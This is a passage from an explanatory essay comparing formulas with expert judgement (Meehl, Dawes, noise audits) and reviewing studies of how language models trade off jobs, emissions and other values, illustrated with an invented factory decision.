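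In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished the facts used in a prediction from the way someone combines them. For example, a formula can include an interviewer's impression, and a doctor can combine test scores in his head. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared formulas with expert judgment, and in all of them the formula predicted at least as well as the experts.

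*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove and others, collected 136 studies that compared experts with formulas on subjects including medical diagnosis, success at work and bankruptcy. The formula did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and 65 were roughly a draw. A study counted as a draw if the gap was smaller than roughly that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The eight studies in which the experts did better had nothing obvious in common.

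A separate review of 67 studies in mental health, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), found statistical methods only "somewhat" more accurate than experts. So the experts were often about as good as the formula but rarely better.

### Why a formula built from a judge beats the judge

Researchers can also build a formula from an expert's judgements. They ask the expert to judge many cases, such as patients or students, find the weights that best reproduce those judgements, and apply the weights in the same way to every case. The formula uses no data on what happened to the patients or students, yet it usually predicts their outcomes better than the expert does.

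*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared experts with several formulas in five studies. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

| What people predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
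| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in a laboratory | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The usual explanation is that the formula removes random variation. We can think of each judgement as

judgement = the judge's usual rule + random variation

If the random part has nothing to do with the outcome, it weakens the judge's predictions by a predictable amount:

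judge's correlation = rule's correlation × √(share of the variation in judgements that comes from the rule)

For example, if the rule accounts for half of the variation, the square root of that share is about 0.71, so a rule with a correlation of 0.50 produces judgements with a correlation of 0.35. The Illinois judges' rules had an average correlation of 0.50 and their judgements 0.33. On this simple account, their rules explained only about 44% of the variation in their predictions. The rest probably included little real insight that a weighted sum can't capture, because otherwise the judges should have beaten their own models.

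Dawes and a colleague then compared the experts' weights with random ones. For each study, they generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against. On average, these formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both.

This happens because different sets of weights often give similar rankings. Suppose two facts, X and Y, are unrelated and measured on comparable scales. A score that counts X twice as much as Y has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts Y twice as much as X. Most of the accuracy comes from choosing relevant facts and knowing whether each should raise or lower the score. Dawes summed this up with a line from his earlier work: "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

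People can assess individual considerations usefully even when they combine them poorly. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors described features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' descriptions of the features did.

Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time, and models of their judgments about 72%. When another researcher rescaled the lopsided financial figures before building the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than both the officers and the models.

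### How much professionals differ on the same case

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, called unwanted variation of this kind "noise". Firms can measure it with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same case separately. To get the noise score, the firm divides the difference between each pair of answers by the pair's average, then averages the results. Collins points out on his blog that nobody needs to know the right answer to calculate it.

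strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports the results for one insurance company. The median difference between underwriters pricing the same policy was 55%, and between claims adjusters assessing the same claim it was 43%. With a difference of 55%, two underwriters whose quotes averaged €10,000 would be asking for €7,250 and €12,750. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes an investment firm whose analysts all received the same accounts for one company. Any two of their valuations differed by 44% on average.

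*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a customer of another firm, a financial services company, who discovered the problem by accident. The customer sent the same application to two of the company's offices, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor.

Underwriters are supposed to set the same price for the same risk, so differences between them are a fault, but differences between factory boards may not be. In The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, Kahneman limits the term "noise" to unwanted variation and says diversity of opinion is desirable in many situations. Two boards may weigh jobs differently because their towns differ or because they hold different values.

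A single director who gives different answers to the same question is harder to defend. Suppose a director of the invented firm values a job at €32,000 on average, but the figure varies from day to day with a standard deviation of €6,000. With carbon at €350 a tonne, Keep is better than Automate if a job is worth more than €29,000. The director would therefore choose Automate on about 31% of days and Keep on the rest, with no change in the facts or in what he cares about. A program with the figure fixed at €32,000 would choose Keep every time.

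Besides using a program, people can average several independent judgements, as Kahneman and Sibony recommend. If four directors all valued a job at about €32,000, and their valuations varied from day to day as much as the first director's but independently of each other, their average would vary half as much, and they would choose Automate about 16% of the time. They would have to write down their figures before talking, though. Sibony notes that in most companies people discuss a question first and move towards the boss's view.

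### Simplifying a trade-off or refusing it

People also depart from their own weights because they stop weighing when there is too much to consider. In *Task Complexity and Contingent Processing in Decision Making*, Payne (1976) had people choose between flats described on several criteria. With two flats, they tended to let the good points of each make up for the bad ones. With more, they quickly eliminated some after looking at only part of the information. A director with a long list of options might reject Retrofit for its €112 unit cost before looking at the 25,000 tonnes of CO2 it saves compared with Keep. The director might give that saving a good deal of weight if Retrofit and Keep were the only options.

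People may also object to the trade itself. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, found that people were morally outraged by proposals to buy and sell things such as human organs and votes. In another experiment, they described a hospital administrator who could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he deliberated for a long time, even when he went on to save the boy. When he instead had to choose between two boys who both needed the transplant, participants approved of long deliberation.

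Pricing a job is probably less offensive than pricing a child, but the invented firm's board would face something close to Tetlock's case if it added workplace accidents to its criteria. A director who named a price for a serious injury might look callous, so he has a reason to say only that safety comes first. The board would still approve some safety measures and reject others as too expensive, and those decisions would imply a price that nobody had examined. A program needs a figure or a rule for safety before it can rank the plans, so the board would at least have to discuss one. It could still decide that some risks are unacceptable no matter how much money they would save.

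### Language models on tasks with a best strategy

Formulas have beaten human judges since the 1920s, but language models don't weigh considerations by a fixed formula. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five language models with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks, with 120 people on each task. Newer models have since replaced all five.

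- In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose repeatedly from four decks of cards. Two decks pay more each time but carry penalties that make them worse in the long run. Players have to discover this over 80 rounds.
- In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players can see how many there are of each colour. They guess the colour and bet between 5% and 95% of their points on it, for 64 rounds.
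- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match items by colour, shape or number without being told which rule applies. The rule changes after eight correct matches in a row.

| Model | Iowa: lead over people, in standard deviations | Cambridge, compared with people | Wisconsin, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | Same | Better |
| o4-mini | 2.4 | Better | Better |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.5 | Better | Better |
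| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0 | Worse | Better |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5 | Better | Same |

The models did very well overall, though the human participants were students with an average age of 19, not experienced decision-makers. Some models were also more consistent than the people. Li and colleagues estimated how reliably each player picked the deck that seemed best to them at that point. On their scale, the average person and Gemini both scored 0.41, while o4-mini scored 0.90.

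The Cambridge results need more careful interpretation because the score favours betting heavily despite the risk of large losses. The strategy with the highest expected score is to bet 95% of one's points on the likelier colour every time. A player who starts with 100 points and uses this strategy for eight rounds, one for each colour ratio that Li and colleagues used, ends with about 2,060 points on average. But about 64% of the time, the player loses at least two bets and finishes with fewer than 20 points. People bet less when the odds were close, which is reasonable for anyone who minds losing nearly everything. o4-mini and DeepSeek bet around 90% whatever the odds, and had the highest scores.

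Guessing the less likely colour is a mistake whatever the player thinks about risk. All five models almost always avoided it, while people often made it when the boxes were split six to four. This is better evidence than their total scores that the models weighed the odds well.

The models were not perfectly consistent, either. When Li and colleagues reworded the tasks for GPT-4o, it kept choosing the likelier colour in every version of the Cambridge task except those set in economics and medicine. A weighted sum will produce the same judgement until someone changes it, as Sibony says of algorithms in general, but anyone who wants the same consistency from a language model has to test for it.

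### When there is no outcome to check

In nearly all these studies, researchers could check who was right, for example by seeing whether a parolee reoffended or which deck of cards paid more. But no later event will show the board whether a job was worth 60 or 90 tonnes of CO2.

Even in medicine, where doctors can eventually learn who was ill, outcomes don't show how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more case. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared doctors with formulas for diagnosing disease and concluded that the differences were probably due to how much evidence each required before calling a patient ill. Requiring less evidence misses fewer sick people but sends more healthy ones for treatment. According to the review, the better method therefore depends on the benefits and harms of each result.

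The advantage of removing random variation also applies to the factory. In the example of the wavering director, the program only had to follow his average view more closely than he did, so it didn't matter whether €32,000 was correct. Consistency can also save money when nobody knows the right rate, as it does when ministries share a carbon value.

Dawes's result about equal weights carries over much less well, because it depends on the facts in the formula not being negatively correlated. Good students tend to have both high test scores and high grades, so it makes little difference which counts for more. But on a Pareto frontier, an option that beats another on one criterion has to do worse on at least one other. Among the invented factory's five efficient options, low cost and local jobs have a correlation of −0.89. With the two criteria on comparable scales, a score that counts low cost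 twice as much as jobs has a correlation of about −0.3 with one that counts jobs twice as much as low cost. If the criteria were uncorrelated, that figure would be 0.80. Options that rank high under one set of weights tend to rank low under the other, so the board can't assume that roughly sensible weights will be good enough.

Dawes did recommend formulas for some decisions without a measurable outcome. His main example is the choice of a new bullet for the Denver police in 1974. The police wanted a bullet that stopped attackers better, but civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers which effects mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the effects equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers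 better than the old one and was less likely to injure people or endanger bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

The new bullet was better than the old one on everything the policymakers had listed, so replacing the old one required no weights, just as the board needed none to rule out Patch. But Dawes mentions in a footnote that eight bullets were Pareto-efficient. Equal weights gave one of them the highest score, and nobody could check whether it was the best of the eight. The result was good because the experts had dealt with the facts separately and all sides could accept the choice.

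The board could divide its own decision in the same way. The research gives good reason to use a formula to predict whether laid-off workers will find new jobs within a year, a prediction that can later be checked. No later result can show how much the workers' difficulties should count against lower emissions. The studies support letting a machine apply the board's weights, but give no reason to think it would choose better weights than the board would.

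### Noticing the exceptional fact

The main defence of human judgement is that people notice things a formula leaves out. Meehl himself gave the standard example, in which a formula gives an 84% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night. Anybody who then learned that the professor had broken his leg and was in a hip cast would ignore the formula.

Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that it justifies much. When an expert and a formula agree, they are right or wrong together. If experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, and the studies show they aren't.

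Grove and Meehl also saw a gap in this argument. An expert may disagree with the formula because he has noticed a real exception or because he is inconsistent. Suppose he disagrees with it in 20 cases. In 5 of them he has noticed something unusual, and he is right 4 times. In the other 15 he has merely been inconsistent, and he is right 5 times. Overall, the formula is right 11 times and the expert 9. If he had followed the formula except in those 5 unusual cases, he would have been right 14 times. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement.

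Economists have since studied people who see a formula's recommendation and can overrule it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, looked at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, but the other 10% did better. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

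So exceptions do help, but most people find too many of them. Grove and Meehl explain that the broken leg is an easy case because nobody doubts that the leg is in a cast or that a cast keeps a man at home. A plant manager who knows that the town's only other large employer is closing next month has a nearly as solid reason to make an exception, because the effect on people looking for work is fairly clear. His feeling that this workforce is special is a much weaker reason to make one.

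The evidence against overruling a formula also comes from cases where the outcome could be checked. If the manager keeps the jobs because he thinks they matter more in this town than the board's figure allows, no later event can show that he was wrong. The board can still ask for his reason and check whether it applies at the firm's other plants. Dawes made a similar point about university admissions. A committee that admits a student with a low score because of some special talent turns away another with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

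## What trade-offs language models make

A board that asks a language model whether to keep 500 jobs or avoid 30,000 tonnes of CO2 will usually get a recommendation, even if the board hasn't given the model a price for either. The recommendation implies a rate of exchange between jobs and emissions. Researchers try to infer such rates with choice experiments and similar surveys.

### Jobs, pollution and growth

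Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to act as a minister or central bank governor and score a proposed policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). The five policies were a stimulus package, an interest-rate decision, freer trade, tax reform and regulatory reform. Each came with forecasts for seven outcomes, and each outcome had two levels, such as inflation of 5% or near 2%. This made 128 combinations for each policy and 640 scenarios in all. Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times and estimated how much each outcome changed the score.

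| Outcome | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| High unemployment | −15.9 |
| More environmental harm | −14.5 |
| More inequality | −14.3 |
| Risk to financial stability | −12.7 |
| High public debt | −9.0 |
| High inflation | −7.1 |
| High growth | +2.9 |

The effects are nearly additive. Their sizes total about 76 points, and the average score fell by 73 points, from 99.3 for the best combination of outcomes to 25.9 for the worst. GPT-4o-mini therefore behaved much like a weighted sum in this experiment, although nobody had given it any weights to use.

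Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left of centre, because unemployment, inequality and the environment moved the scores more than growth, debt and inflation did. But each figure in the table depends on how large a change the scenario described, so the figures can't be read as weights. Growth was either 2 or 0.5 points above the baseline forecast, a gap of only 1.5 points, and no scenario included a recession. The two inflation levels were about 3 points apart. Per percentage point, growth moved the score by about 2.0 points and inflation by about 2.4, so the two counted nearly equally.

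For the environment, the scenarios stated only whether CO2 emissions and local pollution would increase or decrease, not by how much. The invented factory's board therefore can't work out from the −14.5 how many tonnes of emissions GPT-4o-mini would accept to save a job.

Chupilkin also ran the stimulus scenarios on four other models. The last column gives the drop in score from high unemployment divided by the drop from environmental harm.

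| Model | High unemployment | Environmental harm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −17.5 | −11.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −22.6 | −15.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | −36.1 | −22.6 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −12.1 | −6.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −41.7 | −10.4 | 4.0 |

For changes of the size described, all five models scored a policy with more pollution higher than one with high unemployment. The strength of this preference varied between models, though Chupilkin calls the results remarkably consistent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet deducted more points for high unemployment than the roughly 38 it deducted for the six other bad outcomes combined. It came close to applying a threshold, under which hardly anything could make up for high unemployment. In the other four models' scores, other outcomes could make up for it much more easily.

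All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. They had to answer with a single number and no explanation, while many current models can work through a problem before they answer. Chupilkin also didn't compare the models with people. Finance ministers or voters who read the same forecasts might put unemployment first too, so the experiment can't show whether the models lean further left than people do.

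### An AI manager and four groups of people

The weight a model actually gives each outcome is easier to infer when the experiment measures every outcome in the same unit. Foster and Rawski did this in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, as the manager of a simulated firm. In each of 1,000 scenarios, the model chose from two to five options for the wage, the product's price and quantity, or the effort spent on reducing pollution. It was shown how each option would affect shareholders, employees, consumers and society, all in the same unit. Shareholders gained the profit, employees gained whatever they earned above the least they would accept, and society bore the remaining pollution.

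Foster and Rawski assumed that the manager's choices followed this formula, apart from random variation:

value = (*a*S^*ρ* + *b*E^*ρ* + *c*C^*ρ* + *d*P^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

S, E, C and P are the welfare of shareholders, employees, consumers and the public, and the weights *a* to *d* add up to 1. *ρ* controls how easily a gain for one group makes up for a loss to another, and is unrelated to the *ρ* in the discounting formula. When *ρ* is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. At lower values, each further gain to the same group counts for less.

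With no instructions about the firm, the model gave employees a weight of 0.38 and shareholders 0.34, with a *ρ* of 0.79. These similar weights can still produce quite unequal results. A higher wage moves money directly from shareholders to employees, and under the estimated formula, the best way to divide a sum between them gives employees about 64%. The estimate of *ρ* is imprecise, and values at the two ends of its 95% confidence interval give employees 59% and 83%.

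Society's weight was only 0.15. If we treat the formula as a weighted sum, this manager would count €350 of climate damage as equal to about €156 of profit. That figure is very rough because pollution enters the formula as a negative amount, and a negative number raised to the power 0.79 is not a real number. The estimate therefore depends on how Foster and Rawski handled this.

They then tried two ways of changing the weights. One was to tell the model what kind of firm it worked for and what the firm's strategy was. The other was to fine-tune it, or train it further, on 10,000 example scenarios in which the preferred answer followed the weights they wanted.

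| Treatment | Shareholders | Employees | Consumers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Told it runs a profit-maximising firm | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Told to balance all four groups | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Told it runs a non-profit | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned for profit alone | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned for equal weights | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
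| Fine-tuned as a non-profit | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

A short description of the firm removed nearly all the weight the model put on consumers and society. Yet telling the model that it ran a non-profit lowered the weight on shareholders only from 0.34 to 0.30, although non-profits don't have shareholders. Fine-tuning brought the weights closer to the researchers' targets but didn't reach them. The model trained for profit alone gave shareholders a weight of 0.73 instead of 1. For the model trained as a non-profit, the target was 0.

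Fine-tuning works better for simpler preferences. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an open model towards chosen attitudes to financial risk, and its choices closely matched the targets. Each target was a single number, but a firm with four groups to satisfy needs the model to learn four weights and *ρ* together. A board that wants a model to apply its own trade-off between jobs and carbon should test the fine-tuned model on new choices, even if training seemed to go well.

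Foster and Rawski's experiment shows that a model can have measurable weights that nobody chose, and that a few lines about the firm can change them. Their model was small even for 2024. They also had no human managers for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether one would have treated the public better.

### What models would pay for nature

Jaung's *Does artificial intelligence care about nature more than we do?* compares language models with people, using published choice experiments from 21 countries that measured what people would pay for things such as forests, clean air, wildlife habitat and less waste. Jaung gave the same choices to three open models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and estimated their willingness to pay. The models valued environmental improvements more highly than the people did, and the gap was widest in Western countries. The models put especially high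 values on nature that nobody uses, either for its own sake or for future generations.

The three models also differed from one another, so the result doesn't show a single set of AI values. Jaung's account gives the direction of the gap but not its size. A 10% gap would hardly matter to a planner who already faces official carbon prices that differ by a factor of three, but a tenfold gap would change most decisions.

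*Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models from the United States, Europe and China, including recent ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models responded to 17 statements from a German survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people had answered in 2024. One statement was that everyone should be prepared to accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment. The responses produced two scores from 0 to 10, one for concern about environmental problems and one for beliefs about them.

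Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the average German on both scales, and four scored below on both. Twenty-two models were within one standard deviation of the German average, so their answers would not have stood out among those of ordinary respondents.

Kunkel and colleagues also asked the models what a tonne of CO2 costs society and what emitting one should cost. Most answers were between €50 and €200, well below the €300 that the German environment agency estimated for 2024, even when it gave future people's welfare somewhat less weight. Eleven models answered about €100 or less, near the price of a European emissions permit, which averaged €73 at auction in 2025. They may have repeated a price that appears often in their training data.

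These carbon prices affect the factory decision more than the models' attitudes do. Keep is better than Automate if a job is worth more than €11,000 a year at a carbon price of €50 a tonne, €20,000 at €200, or €26,000 at the agency's €300. A board that took its carbon price from one of these models would therefore keep the jobs more readily than a board that used the agency's estimate, even if the model had expressed greener views than most Germans.

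Willingness to pay was only weakly related to the other measures in the study. Kunkel and colleagues warn against reading too much into the willingness-to-pay answers, because the same model's answer about spending on ecosystems could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether they asked for it in billions or trillions. They also had no human answers to the price questions. Their evidence that models are greener than people is therefore about attitudes, and a person can agree that everyone should live more modestly without accepting any particular carbon price.

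Investment decisions test more directly whether models would give up money for other values. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models*, Li and Yu (2026) gave major models surveys that professional and private investors had already answered about environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. The models were more willing than the investors to sacrifice returns for ESG improvements, and their answers varied much less.

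Not every comparison finds a large gap between models and people. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, with a broadly representative sample of Americans. It presented pairs of life stories that differed in features such as income, length of life and working conditions, and asked which life the reader would prefer to have. The model valued several of these features about as much as people did. The model's choice also predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

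That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because a model can predict individuals' choices better than other people can just by always giving the majority's answer. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first life in a pair. Two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time, because both choose the first life 49% of the time and both choose the second 9% of the time. A model that always chooses the first life will agree with a random person 70% of the time. But its answers would leave out the 30% who disagree, and in a factory town those might be the people who work at the plant.

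### Order, wording and role

A model's rate of exchange is useful only if it stays roughly the same when someone asks the question differently. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested this with hotel rooms in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*. They asked models to choose a room for a user from each of 240 pairs, with rooms costing between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night, and calculated willingness to pay for each feature in Hong Kong dollars a night. They compared these values with those Masiero and colleagues estimated in 2015 for guests of a Hong Kong hotel.

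| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Use of a smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |

Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o date from 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 2026. Gemini was closest to the guests on four of the five features, but it still valued the club at twice as much as they did and the view at a third as much. The researchers stress that the human values are a reference, not the right answers.

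Part of the gap came from how Reusens and colleagues had described the rooms. The text about the club mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When they cut those details and said only whether the user had access, all three models' values for the club fell by almost half. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two.

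A view described as better may deserve a higher price, but the order in which the rooms are listed gives no information about the view's worth. When the researchers swapped the two rooms in each pair, GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 and Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while Gemini's hardly changed. The researchers left out several smaller models because they did so badly, including one that always chose whichever room came first.

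Buchanan and Foster explain why such shifts can go unnoticed. They asked twelve models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks, and allowed only a one-letter answer. Before a model writes a letter, it calculates a score for every possible piece of text, and the logit formula turns these scores into probabilities. Researchers can read the scores directly in an open model, whereas with people they have to estimate the values behind the choices.

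The twelve models ranked investments consistently and rejected any that were worse on both return and risk. But moving an option within the list could change its score, and so could adding a third option that was plainly worse than another. These changes usually affected how strongly a model preferred one option, and reversed its choice only when two options were close.

The two leading options at the factory could well be close in value. In the earlier choice experiment example, Keep had a value of −8.6 and Automate −9.1, which gave Keep a 62% chance of being chosen. If listing Automate first adds 0.8 to its value, Keep's chance drops to about 43% and Automate becomes the model's most likely answer. If Keep had led by 3 points, the same shift would only have lowered its chance from 95% to 90%. Order therefore distorts the model's choice most when the options are close, which is also when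 a board is most likely to want advice.

Telling the model who it is advising can have a much larger effect. When Reusens and colleagues described a user as a business traveller whose company was paying and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible, Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for the hotel club jumped to HK$92,562 a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. The calculation divides by the coefficient for price, so the estimate becomes very large when a model almost stops responding to price. It doesn't mean that Gemini would have paid that much.

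When the user was described as a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. A user would want some change, because the description contains real information about the budget. But a student might pay a few dollars more for a room that can be cancelled, and Gemini no longer made that kind of trade. The models also reacted strongly to past choices, valuing the club six to ten times as much after three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room.

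Kunkel and colleagues found that professional roles also change the environmental attitudes expressed in models' answers. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 with roles such as chief financial officer and advocate for an environmental group. In one version they assigned the role to the model, and in the other the user claimed it. They measured how far the answers moved on the two attitude scales.

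| Model | Average shift when the model has the role | Average shift when the user has it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Nearly all of the 31 models had scored between 6 and 10 on both scales, so a shift of almost 2 points is large. The shift is also harder to defend when the role belongs to the user. A finance director and an environmental officer who ask about the same factory should get the same facts. If the board has decided how much weight to give economic gain, jobs and environmental cost, they should also get the same ranking. But if they tell the model their jobs, each may get advice that agrees with them.

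The instability gives people who want a particular result an easy way to get it. A company selling the cleaner equipment for Retrofit could write three attractive sentences about that option and one dull sentence about Keep. Wording can sway human directors too, just as changing the question reversed most people's preference in the road safety experiment. But a board can test a model much more thoroughly than it can test a director. It can swap the order of the options, make their descriptions equally long and change the stated role, then run the choice hundreds of times in an afternoon. If the recommendation stays the same, wording is less likely to explain it.

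### Whether survey answers predict actions

All the experiments so far asked models to answer questions. A firm that let a model run part of its business would want to know whether it would act in line with its answers. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared the two. They used 15 standard tests of preferences, each aimed at something like concern for others, dislike of inequality or concern for the environment. They also had the models play three games in which these aims conflict with the player's own gain:

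- In a public goods game, players decide how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone.
- In a collective-risk dilemma, players must together contribute enough to avoid a likely disaster.
- In a common-pool resource dilemma, players take from a shared stock, such as a fishery, that they can exhaust.

Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models behaved in the games. A model might show concern for the environment in a test about the environment alone, but still put its own payoff first when the two conflicted. However, a model's behaviour in one game helped to predict its behaviour in the others, so the models followed a pattern that the usual tests could miss.

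It is hard to work out which trade-offs a model makes because bad planning can look like selfishness. A model that takes too many fish in the first round of the fishery game may give little weight to the fishery, or it may consider only the current round and fail to predict that the stock will collapse. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated how much a player values each outcome together with how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, and how often it repeats its last move or acts at random. Their method predicted new choices better than one that assumed the models planned perfectly.

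A firm needs to know why a model makes a poor trade-off, because different causes have different remedies. If a model that manages a plant's maintenance keeps postponing a repair that would cut emissions, raising the carbon price in its instructions will help only if the price was too low. If the model plans one month at a time and the savings come after a year, a higher price may change little.

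Abels and colleagues also instructed the models to follow 24 sets of priorities. The priorities the researchers inferred from the models' choices in the games broadly matched the instructions, but the differences varied with the model, the game and the value. A written instruction to protect jobs would probably make a model give more weight to jobs, but a firm would have to observe the model's behaviour to find out how much more.

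### Error or correction

Suppose a model consistently valued carbon at €500 a tonne, while people in the invented factory's town valued it at €200, and both valued a job at €32,000 a year. Keep is the best option on the town's figures, but Automate is the best on the model's, and 500 people would lose their jobs because of the difference in carbon values.

One reading is that the model has made a mistake, because a firm or government that asks for advice wants it to reflect its own priorities or the public's, not the model's. Jaung points out who this might harm. Closing a fishing ground may help the ecosystem but ruin a family that makes its living there, while the model that recommends closure loses nothing. If the model's high value for nature comes from writing in rich countries, applying it everywhere would impose those countries' priorities on poorer people.

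Jaung also sets out the other reading, that people undervalue nature and the model corrects for this. People choose under pressure from prices and the need for work, while environmental damage builds up slowly and falls largely on people who aren't yet born and can't be surveyed. If those pressures distort human choices, advice that matched those choices would repeat the distortion. The ethical objection to discounting future people's welfare gives this reading some support.

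Both of these readings predict a gap between models and people, so finding one doesn't show which reading is right. Jaung's result about Western countries doesn't settle it either. He suggests that the models reflect the strong concern for nature common in wealthier societies. But if they reflected the views of ordinary people there, the gap should have been smallest in those countries. More likely, the models reflect the views of people who write about the environment online, who care more about it than their neighbours do. That would count against the correction reading, since writing more doesn't make someone more far-sighted, although these writers may also know more about the subject.

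Better evidence would first separate forecasts from values. In Li and Yu's study, the models predicted larger extra returns from firms with good ESG records than the human investors did. Comparing these predictions with the firms' later returns would show whether a factual error explains part of the models' stronger preference for such firms or part of the investors' weaker one. Only the difference that remains when both use the same forecasts reflects a difference in values.

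A second test would vary when the benefits arrive. If models correct short-sightedness, the gap between their valuations and people's should be large for species and the climate, where the damage lasts for decades, and small for things people enjoy at once. But in the hotel experiment, all three models paid far more than the guests for the hotel club and free cancellation, neither of which affects future generations. They paid less for the view, so they didn't overpay for everything. Still, a high value for forests would be weak evidence of foresight if the same model also overpays for a hotel club.

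Researchers could also run a choice experiment in the factory town, give residents good evidence about long-term climate damage and a few days to discuss it, and then repeat the experiment. To keep the discussion balanced, residents would also need to hear about the effects of unemployment. If their carbon value rose from €200 towards €500, the model's figure would look more like the one people reach after careful thought. If it stayed at €200 even though they understood the evidence, it would be hard to justify calling the model's figure a correction.

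These tests are of little use for a model whose values change with the order of the options or the user's job title. If a few words can move its answers in either direction, the model does not provide a settled figure to correct towards. Gemini 3.1 Pro's steadier answers in the hotel experiment suggest that this may improve, but a model that is consistent about hotel rooms could still be erratic about jobs.

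The idea that models are correcting human errors is more plausible for carbon than for jobs, because estimates of climate damage provide a standard independent of both the model and the survey. Even for carbon, most of the models in Kunkel and colleagues' study gave prices below the German agency's figure, so following them would have meant doing less about emissions than the agency's estimate supports. No comparable estimate exists for what a job means to a particular town. If a model values jobs more or less than the residents do, the best evidence of who is right would be whether the residents change their minds once they know what they would lose by following the model's advice.

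## Choices in which no option is best

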